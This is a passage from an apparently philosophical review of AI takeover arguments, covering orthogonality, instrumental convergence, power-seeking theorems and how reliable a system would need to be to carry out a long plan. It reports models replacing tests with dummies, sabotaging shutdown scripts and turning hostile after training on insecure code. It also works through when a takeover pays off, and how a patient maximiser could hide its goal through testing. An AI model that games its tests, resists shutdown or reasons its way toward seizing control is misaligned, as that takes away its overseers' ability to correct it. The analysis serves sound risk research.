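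Grace described a possible future in which people mostly wanted systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Since then, commercial pressure to build agents has grown, and companies now train and sell them for long tasks. An agent with only fixed responses would get stuck when it met an unfamiliar error message, so training for these tasks selects for adapting to obstacles. It doesn't necessarily select for pursuing one outcome across all tasks, and the mixture of habits that Greenblatt found in two Claude models seems closer to Grace's weak pseudo-agents than to a maximiser. Still, a takeover might not require anything close to an ideal maximiser. Grace says that people may not be very far along the spectrum towards maximisers themselves, but are already similar enough to them to be alarming.

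### The orthogonality thesis

Strong goal-directedness is dangerous only if the goal is harmful. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. Bostrom therefore argued against assuming that a very intelligent system will have good goals, as some people do.

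Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His basic reason for the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also draws on Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about what is good and still have no wish to bring it about. Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough existing desire might outweigh any motivating belief. A highly intelligent system might never form such beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful planning system so unlike a human mind that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs or desires.

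Bostrom borrows another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he knows that pain feels just as bad on Tuesdays. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and those skills determine what a system can do to the world.

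The orthogonality thesis has narrower and stronger versions. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. The strong form in Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds that an intelligent agent can pursue a given goal with no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and an agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way.

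The example is persuasive about reasoning, but it is little help in judging how hard it would be to build an agent with that goal. Bostrom notes that his thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the rest of it.

### Possible, likely and independent

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people confuse Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with two stronger claims. Bostrom and Armstrong argue that intelligent systems with harmful goals are possible. A stronger claim is that such systems are reasonably likely. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are independent, so that knowing how intelligent a system is reveals nothing about its goals. In a small poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence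 and goals. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility.

Huemer concludes that a takeover by malfunction is very unlikely, so showing that a capable system could have a harmful goal doesn't refute him. But his critics don't need to show that intelligence and goals are independent either. Suppose that one in ten weak systems has a harmful goal, but only one in a thousand highly capable systems does. Intelligence would then be a strong sign of good aims, but one in a thousand is still far higher than the one in a hundred billion billion chance that twenty random choices would produce a takeover plan. For a takeover, the harmful goal must also favour taking control, and the plan must succeed. The reply to Huemer works only if training produces harmful goals in capable systems at some appreciable rate, and we cannot infer that rate from the orthogonality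 thesis.

There are reasons to think that the probability of a capable system having a harmful goal will be low. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that almost all developers want systems whose motives are compatible with human life, and that these may be about as easy to produce as any others. Huemer adds that more intelligent people are less likely to want to hurt others, and that people have not tried to exterminate ants, though he admits that a single intelligent species is little evidence. People also share the same evolved emotions, which a machine need not have. Bostrom illustrates how similar human minds are by describing the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours in the space of possible minds. People also destroy many ant nests while building roads, without any wish to harm the ants.

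Grace questions whether a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. People's values differ, and few would call it a catastrophe if somebody with slightly different values had more influence over the future. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile: a machine that had all of them except an aversion to boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one good moment. Grace compares leaving out one value to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but a network trained on photographs almost never does. She makes an exception for the kind of model that Carlsmith calls a schemer.

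The training experiments partly support both sides. The CoinRun agents stayed close to the intended goal, as Grace would expect, but the models trained on insecure code moved much further from it. Neither result shows how often the most capable systems would develop harmful goals.

### Too confused to be dangerous

Some critics think the combination of high capability and a harmful goal is incoherent. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises a scenario in which people tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. He argues that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable could not also believe that benevolence might mean doing this to people against their will. In 2006, Bill Hibbard made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's example of a machine that learns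 to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with microscopic ones. Hibbard asked how a machine that could control a galaxy could be unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

Loosemore traces the mistake to what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its designers fallible. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error, it would have good reason to believe them. He says the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care." He thinks that reply would contradict what the machine knows about its own fallibility, and that a machine with this flaw would probably redesign itself to remove it.

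However, the reply "I don't care" need not involve a contradiction. Suppose the machine's goal is to raise dopamine levels in human brains. It can agree that its programmers meant something else, that they made an error and that people hate the plan. None of these facts changes which plan produces the most dopamine. Likewise, Hibbard's machine could tell smileys from faces and still make smileys if they satisfied its goal more easily.

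Loosemore's argument works for a different kind of machine, one whose goal is to do what its programmers meant. For that machine, the dopamine plan would rest on a false belief about what they meant, which a superintelligence should be able to correct by asking them. Yudkowsky worries that if a machine aims at the programmers' satisfaction, it might alter their brains until they said yes. Loosemore answers that a machine instructed to check before acting would have to ask before it altered anyone. That is correct if the instruction controls what the machine does, but the difficult part is giving a machine a goal or rule that does so.

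As an alternative to machines with explicit goal statements, he proposed swarm relaxation, a design in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. No single faulty line could then determine everything the machine did. Modern neural networks are closer to this design than to the logical machines he criticised. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current models also learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, because their training begins with vast amounts of human writing. Developers can therefore aim training at concepts the model already understands, which the older scenarios did not allow for. But the essay also acknowledges that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. Networks without any explicit goal statement have still learned to cheat.

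### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon accept that a system can be very good at achieving a bad goal, but doubt that such a system would be beyond human control. They argue that the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape control refers to general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater in nearly every domain. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

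Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program that represents only the board is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of things beyond the board, such as its need for electricity and the fact that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can consider such things would not also consider whether winning is worth the harm.

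The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent Go program could consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them without giving up its goal of winning. Whether it would accept that keeping promises is better depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim may be false, and intelligence should make a system less likely to believe false claims. If "better" refers to some moral code, the program could agree and keep playing to win.

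Häggström also explains why such a system would normally keep its goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by its current goal, and the change would usually result in fewer paperclips. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

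The general who gives up a battle fits this account, because he changes an instrumental goal to serve a final one. But people sometimes change which things they value for their own sake. Häggström attributes this to our confusion about what our final goals are, if we have any. He also says that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this defence is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

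His argument therefore works best for a system that already has one fixed goal, and trained models don't clearly have one. A system with a mixture of habits might change a lot as it reflected. Häggström suggests thinking of its goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. If it could settle almost anywhere, the orthogonality thesis would be roughly right. If it could settle on only a few goals, developers would need to find out which were good and start the system near one of those. Unless something favours the good goals, reflection could make a harmless system harmful as easily as it could make a harmful system harmless.

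Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their argument gives Huemer only limited support. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity without general superintelligence if it were superior in a few strategically important domains. And a system that eventually recognized that its goal was wrong would prevent the harm only if it did so before carrying out its plan.

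### Moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. One might then hope that a superintelligence would discover that killing people is wrong, just as it would discover new theorems, and act accordingly. This hope rests on three assumptions, which Häggström together calls the Moral Realism Tall Order: moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them will make it act on them. The last assumption is a strong version of moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it to some degree.

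Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks the real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung mainly argues that even strong internalism would not protect anyone. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers about right and wrong but have no inclination to act on them. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say that when the professor calls something wrong, he is not expressing a genuine moral judgement, because the motivation is missing. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and go on killing. Internalism would imply only that its statement was insincere or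 did not have the usual meaning, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

Some realists would object that such a machine is not fully intelligent because it lacks a form of understanding. Bostrom anticipates this objection by allowing that the machine may not be fully rational. It could still predict and plan better than any human. The moral truth might also be unwelcome. Häggström recalls that Bostrom raised the possibility in 2014 that, if pleasure is all that matters, a moral superintelligence might turn human bodies into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

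Dung's reply works less well against a more modest claim. The philosopher Peter Railton has argued that sensitivity to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together, so removing one would damage the other. If so, most very capable systems might be decent in practice, though an indecent one would still be possible. Dung answers that skill at moral reasoning doesn't supply a motive. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the same training tends to produce both the skill and the motive.

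Dung offers some evidence on that question. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train systems to score highly on almost any measure, even a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because this earned points. Dung infers that the reward determines the goal, but the link is looser than he suggests, because the agents' goal in CoinRun differed from the reward. This looser link doesn't make it any safer to assume that a capable system will have good goals. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward can also produce broad competence at complex real-world tasks. If only certain rewards can, this may limit which goals a highly capable system can have.

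### Mistakes about facts and unintended goals

The dispute with Loosemore turned on the difference between a false belief and an unintended goal. The same difference shows which malfunctions Huemer's argument covers. Suppose an AI agent manages the stock of a hospital pharmacy. It could go wrong in at least four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | What happens when the agent learns more |
|---|---|---|
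| A slip | It orders 10 boxes of a drug instead of 100 | It sees the shortage and orders more |
| A false belief about the world | It believes that a vaccine keeps at room temperature | The vaccine spoils and the agent revises the belief |
| A false belief about people's wishes | It tries to do what the staff want, and believes they want the cheapest drugs | The staff complain and it changes its orders |
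| An unintended goal | It tries to make the stock records look complete | It gets better at making them look complete |

In the first three cases, the mistake makes the agent worse at what it is trying to do, so the agent has a reason to correct it. The Uber car's failure to recognise Elaine Herzberg was a mistake of this kind. In the last case, every belief the agent has may be true. The staff would call its behaviour an error because they wanted something else, but the behaviour is consistent with the agent's own goal. More intelligence would make the agent better at concealing gaps in the records.

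Some of the behaviour described earlier seems to be of this last kind. GPT-OSS wrote in its reasoning that it was cheating, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually admitted to Greenblatt that it had not followed all its instructions, so neither model needed more information about what people wanted. These cases show that a model can represent the intended task correctly and do something else, though they don't show that either model had a lasting goal.

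The boundary between factual errors and unintended goals is not perfectly sharp, because a false belief damages a plan only if the plan depends on it. A general who has the date of the Battle of Hastings wrong can still win a war. A machine might wrongly believe that people would be happier under its rule, and it could gain power without ever testing that belief. This factual mistake would leave the machine's competence intact, much as an unintended goal would.

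Huemer's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a takeover would result from slips or from false beliefs that a plan would have to rely on. A takeover built on many such mistakes would need them to fit together by luck, and one built on a single large mistake would tend to fail where the plan depended on something false. A capable system with an unintended goal faces neither obstacle. Whether that system is dangerous depends partly on what its goal gives it reason to do, and most unintended goals, such as keeping stock records tidy, have no obvious connection to ruling anyone.

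## Why different goals might lead to the same plan

The hospital pharmacy agent's only goal was to keep the stock records tidy. It could not do that if the staff switched it off or took away its access to the database, so it would have a reason to prevent both. An agent whose goal was to make paperclips or prove theorems would have much the same reason. If gaining control helps achieve most goals in this way, Huemer's "narrow path" need not arise by chance. A system with an almost random goal could work out the plan for itself, as AlphaZero works out a winning sequence of moves.

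This reply does more damage to Huemer's argument than the general point about competence, because it lets the original mistake be almost anything.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

The idea goes back to two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. He argued that all advanced AI systems would probably have some "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom called these papers pioneering and developed the idea in the second half of *The Superintelligent Will*, but he disliked the word "drive". People fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

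Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Examples include survival, resources and better technology. Bostrom uses the thesis to predict some of a capable system's behaviour, even though the system could have almost any final goal under the orthogonality thesis. He expects these predictions to work better for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice what would help them.

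Bostrom argues that if an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent could in many situations help achieve it by still being around. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence. A system whose only goal is to answer the present question doesn't have this reason. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so an agent need not protect any particular copy as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

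An agent also has a reason to keep its final goal, as Häggström's paperclip machine did. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its agreements, and let others inspect it, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, goes further, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals at all. If so, a system could let people change its goal without making any error of reasoning, and the case for including goal preservation on the usual list of instrumental goals would be weaker.

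### Four end states

In a toy example, an agent has two possible moves. The first leads to an end state, A, where the agent stays for good. The second leads to a junction where it can choose between three other end states, B, C and D. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent knows the rewards and goes wherever the reward is highest.

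The four rewards are drawn in the same way and ties have a probability of zero, so each state has one chance in four of having the highest reward. The first move is best only if A has the highest reward. The second is best if B, C or D does, which happens three times in four.

The same result follows without drawing any numbers. Four fixed rewards, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on A in six of these and on another state in the other 18. Suppose A means being switched off, while B, C and D are things the agent can do if it keeps running. The agent then does best by staying on under three quarters of the possible goals, though none of them is about survival itself. If staying on gives access to *n* end states, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), so 99 of them would raise it to 99%.

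These figures count how often the second move is best, but ignore how much better it is. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second move has a cost, *c*, because people resist it. The probability that it is still the better move is then

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

If acting on the tendency carries a penalty of 0.25, the probability falls to about one half, and with a penalty of 0.5 it falls to about 27%. A moderate penalty can therefore eliminate a tendency that most goals share.

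### What the theorem says

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents in a world with a finite number of states and actions, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Each agent has a reward function, which gives every state a number, and always acts optimally for that function.

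They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average covers all the reward functions under consideration, weighted by their probability. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each step counts compared with the step before. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control which state it is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example with four end states and evenly spread rewards, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

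The main condition is that the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after the other, meaning the same futures with the states relabelled. In the example, B serves as the copy of A, and C and D are extra. The two sets of futures must also be separate, so that the agent cannot reach them by a third route. According to the theorem, if the numbers in any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is best for at least as many of these arrangements as the other action is.

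A second version, for agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future, counts only the states or cycles in which an agent can end up. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops at a single final screen, but a player who stays alive can settle into any of thousands of cycles. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most are nothing like the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which value the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

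Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Most real tasks involve hidden information, and trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most" also counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, while developers usually try to choose a good one. Every counting argument depends on how it weights the possible goals. A trained system also may not pursue its reward function at all, as CoinRun showed. The theorem seems more relevant to a goal that a system represents internally and uses in planning, if it has one.

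Options are also of little use to an agent that cannot find them. Any reader could buy the winning lottery ticket by taking the right sequence of actions, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which one path leads to two end states that are easy to find. Another path leads to three, but two of these can each be reached only by choosing one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. A perfect agent has more power on the second path, while an agent that has to learn by trial and error has more on the first. Ruling the world may offer a vast number of options, but they give a system a reason to act only if it can work out how to reach them.

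### Keeping options open without ruling anyone

Seeking power, in the theorem's sense, can be harmless. A robot that avoids knocking over a vase is seeking power, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer possible futures. Turner and colleagues admit that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would take power from others.

Seeking power can also be a detour. In one of their examples, the first move gives access to three end states, while the second gives access to only two of them. With evenly spread rewards, the first move leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, but the second move is best for two thirds of reward functions. The choice is like one between a road that eventually reaches three towns and a direct road to two of them. Most travellers already know where they are going, so they should take the direct road. Likewise, a system whose goal is to make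 software pass its tests can usually edit the software, or cheat on the tests, without first gaining control of a country.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's work on convergence in "Instrumental Divergence". Gallow showed that three constraints on assumptions about agents' desires greatly reduce the number of goals on which the agents would converge. Agents would still tend to keep their options open. But disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to deal with. An agent that favors having options also need not favor making them as secure as possible. It might prefer a building with three exits to one with a single exit, yet have no reason to post guards at all three. Gallow concludes that showing AI systems will seek power in a troubling sense requires more substantial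 assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

Thorstad also raises his own objection, about shutdown. Suppose that an agent can no longer be switched off but can enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, from which it never returns. If Dreamland has six states and replaces A in the toy example, six of the nine end states would be there, so two thirds of the possible goals would favour entering it. With enough of these states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their systems about it.

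That is hard to believe, because a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that it gives up the method that produced the result about shutdown. If a thousand dreams amount to one option, we can no longer use the number of states to judge how likely an agent is to avoid being switched off. The result again depends on how finely somebody divides the possibilities.

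Bostrom's original argument doesn't depend on such a count. Systems trained on software, business and conversation would probably have goals about things outside the machine, which a machine that counts sheep forever can't influence. Systems with such goals would have some reason to keep running. How strong that reason is and what they would do because of it are separate questions.

### From useful to catastrophic

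Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power. The third, which a takeover requires, is that they would pursue so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the first gap with his own attitude to money. More of it would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He illustrates the gap between the second claim and the third with his salary. Hoping to receive it every month is a mild way of pursuing power, but very few people who hope for a salary want permanent control over everyone else.

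To be a threat, a misaligned system would therefore have to be badly misaligned. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal but would not be dangerous. A dangerous system would either care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of the second kind, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with this aim, and it refused to infect anyone. The test is weak, because Jose and Stastny found that a model's stated values were a poor guide to what it would do after further training. But it does show that current models have learned something about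 the other things people care about, whereas Russell's machine had only one aim.

A calculation shows how much depends on the goal. Suppose that an agent can either carry on cooperating or attempt a takeover. Call the value of cooperating *C*, the value of a successful takeover *S* and the value of a failed one *F*, all judged by the agent's own goal. An agent that maximises expected value should make the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than

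(*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

With made-up values, this gives:

| The agent's situation | *C* | *S* | *F* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to finish a report that people also want finished | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| It would get twice as much of what it wants by ruling | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| It wants as many paperclips as possible, without limit | 10⁶ | 10²⁰ | 0 | one in 100 trillion |
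| It wants as many paperclips as possible, and people will replace it tomorrow | 0 | 10²⁰ | 0 | anything above zero |

If an agent cares enough about people keeping control, *S* is lower than *C* and no chance of success is high enough to justify rebelling. The first agent might benefit slightly from control, since it could then stop anyone from interrupting the report. But trying to take control would endanger a result that is already almost certain, so convergence in Bostrom's sense gives this agent very little reason to rebel. The third agent has a reason to rebel at almost any odds, so it is dangerous and the first is not, even though both satisfy the first of Thorstad's three claims.

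Thorstad also argues that the theorem reveals little about any particular agent. An agent might value shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares it with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions quickly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. He is right that counting rearrangements doesn't predict what an agent will do. But his comparison assumes that the person already has decent values. Whether an AI has them depends on whether training reliably instils them, and the models that became hostile after learning to write insecure code show that training can also do the opposite.

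### The charge of incoherence

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, October 2026) makes a more sweeping attack, describing convergence as an intuitive idea that people have relied on far too heavily. Arepo, who also wrote *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, has noticed that people who accept criticism of either orthogonality or convergence tend to fall back on the other. The essay argues that convergence belongs to a class of sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and that such predictions have rarely come true. It also argues that the definition of convergence may be too unclear to predict anything, and that on the best interpretation Arepo can find, its record is much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should have. Arepo criticises how people have applied convergence to the attack on Hugging Face, among other things, and suggests replacing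 convergence with a more grounded framework.

It is fair to call the thesis murky, because "a wide range of goals" could mean most goals that anyone can imagine or most goals that training is likely to produce. The thesis is much more useful in the second sense. But "incoherent" is too strong, because in the example with four end states, every term has a definite meaning and the claim is true. Thorstad's three claims are also clear enough to disagree about.

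An agent that breaks into a company's computers has used drastic means to some end, but a single incident can't show that agents with many different goals would choose the same means. To test for this convergence, researchers would need to give systems many unrelated tasks and see whether they sought the same things, such as money, access or continued operation, without being asked to. The shutdown experiments described earlier come fairly close to such a test. Models sabotaged the shutdown script, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument, but clearer instructions stopped most of the sabotage, so whatever caused it was weak.

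### Whether training would remove unlimited maximisers

The paperclip maker in the table is an unlimited maximiser, a system for which more of one thing is always better and nothing else matters. One argument against expecting such systems is that training and use would eliminate them long before they became dangerous.

According to this argument, a system that cheats a little may get away with it and even earn a higher score, but one that injures a person will probably be switched off, and one that kills a hundred people may bring down the company that made it. A system would benefit from trying to dominate humanity only if it succeeded completely, because any lesser result would get it deleted. Training makes small changes and keeps those that work, so it can't easily lead from minor cheating to successful domination. A system in training usually does best by letting people switch it off,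 because developers keep and improve cooperative systems.

Maximisers would also rebel too early. Suppose a theatre uses an agent that cares only about selling as many tickets as possible, and the owner plans to replace it next month with one that has a different goal. A relaxed agent would accept being replaced. The maximiser is in the position described in the last row of the table, so it would rebel even with almost no chance of success. The rebellion would probably fail, and the agent's developers would learn from it. Maximisers are also poor products. If someone asks for a good colour for a shopfront, an answer today is more useful than a slightly better one after a year of simulations.

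This argument works well for maximisers that act as soon as they have any reason to, but less well for one that can hide its goal and wait. In an imaginary group of 1,000 systems, 900 are harmless, 99 are impatient maximisers and one is a patient maximiser. If each round of testing removes 90% of the impatient ones and none of the others, three rounds leave the 900 harmless systems, the patient one and, on average, a tenth of an impatient one. The share of dangerous systems falls from 10% to about 0.1%, but nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the patient system, which testing can't find. It is uncertain whether a patient maximiser could keep its goal through further training, which might change the goal even if nobody had noticed it.

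The argument also depends on abilities growing gradually and on a takeover being difficult. If a system went straight from being unable to harm anyone to being able to defeat everyone, there would be no failed attempts to learn from. For the argument to hold, someone must also punish the harm. But an army might reward a system for destroying ever larger enemies, and a company might ignore crimes that raise its share price. Systems under those conditions would get practice at the harmful behavior that training was supposed to punish.

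### Muddled agents

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory suggests another reason to doubt that different goals would lead to the same plan. He thinks arguments for this convergence assume a machine that single-mindedly pursues one well-defined goal, which would make it far more coherent than any person or institution. He expects real systems to act in ways that undermine their own goals.

One reply is to consider the US Congress, which was among the least coherent organisations in Sohl-Dickstein's survey. Its members want different things, and it often undoes its own work. But if Congress suddenly had the power to achieve almost anything, it would surely use it, and the rest of the world would be right to worry. So agents with different goals may converge on the same plan even if they are only somewhat coherent. Sohl-Dickstein himself has called losing control of a collection of such messy systems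 worryingly plausible.

However, the example starts by giving Congress the power, which a takeover plan would first have to obtain. An institution too divided to agree on a budget would be bad at secretly raising an army, even if it might make good use of one it already had.

A stronger version of the reply starts from the fact that members with opposed aims can still want the same means. Those who want more hospitals and those who want more warships both need tax revenue. Something similar could happen in an AI system whose goals vary from run to run. Suppose that a plan has 20 steps, that the system has a new random goal at each step, and that three quarters of goals would lead it to take the step that continues the plan. The system then completes the plan with a probability of (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, which is more than 3,000 times the one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 coin tosses right.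 This convergence can give some direction to behaviour that has no single aim, but not much, because each new goal also gives the system a reason to use up what it saved under earlier goals.

### The goals that lead to a takeover plan

A goal has to meet at least three conditions before it favours taking control of humanity. First, it has to give enough weight to what happens later. Suppose a takeover would give the system nothing it wants for three years, then 100 times as much each month as it could get by cooperating. The takeover is worth about 70 times as much as cooperation if each month counts 99% as much as the one before, but less than two billionths as much if each month counts only half as much as the one before.

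The goal also has to be wide in scope, so that events all over the world affect it. Seizing a power station would not improve a chess program's position on the board. And the goal has to be hard to satisfy, because a system whose goal is nearly met has little to gain from a risky plan and much to lose. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. If the machine only needs a proof, it can stop when it has one. It has a use for the whole planet only if it cannot find a proof with fewer computers, or if it keeps trying to become more certain that the proof is right.

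Few of the errors described so far would produce such a goal. Slips don't involve goals at all. The CoinRun agents' goal was to reach the right-hand end of a level, which they could do in seconds. GPT-OSS replaced a test program with a dummy, and once the dummy reported success there was nothing more to gain. Habits like these are systematic, and some are dishonest, but the goals behind them are short-term, narrow and easy to satisfy.

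Two kinds of error come closer to meeting the three conditions. Training on longer projects might turn a short-term goal into a long-term one, as Greenblatt and Mallen suggest for systems that learn to care about how their work will look much later. The three conditions could then develop together, because a system that wants its records to look good for decades has to consider everyone who might inspect them. This is still an extrapolation.

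The other possibility is that a system seeks power for its own sake. A model that has slipped into the character of a fictional tyrant, for example, seeks power because such characters do. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that both learned characters and reinforcement learning could produce this tendency. He adds that current models can be excellent at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. Such a model might successfully carry out dangerous actions as part of a plan that had no realistic chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than a well-planned takeover.

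Convergence is therefore a reply to Huemer only for some mistaken goals. For those goals, it hardly matters how many plans are possible, because a capable system would look for the plan that works. Most of the mistaken goals seen in experiments are not among them, and a goal drawn at random from those experiments would probably lead to nothing worse than a faked test or a misleading report. The danger depends on whether training for longer and more open-ended work changes how common the dangerous goals are.

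## How reliable a system must be to carry out a long plan

Even if an AI system has a goal that favours taking control of humanity, random errors could ruin its plan as it carries it out. If the plan has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the plan works with probability *pⁿ*. A 100-step plan then works about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

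| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A system that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete a plan about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Random error is therefore a much weaker safeguard than the narrow path that Huemer describes. Random choices would almost never complete a plan with twenty decision points, but a system that already knows the plan has an even chance if it gets each step right 96.6% of the time.

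The table assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose instead that half of all systems never make a mistake and the other half succeed at 98% of their steps. Average reliability per step is still 99%, but the average chance of completing 100 steps is 57% instead of 37%, because the failures are concentrated in the worse half.

### Repairs and opponents

A mistake does not always end a plan, because an agent may notice it and try again. If the agent gets a step right with probability *p* and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective reliability per step is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective reliability of 99.9%, so its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Alternatives help in a similar way. If there are three independent ways to do a step and each fails one time in ten, all three fail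 one time in a thousand.

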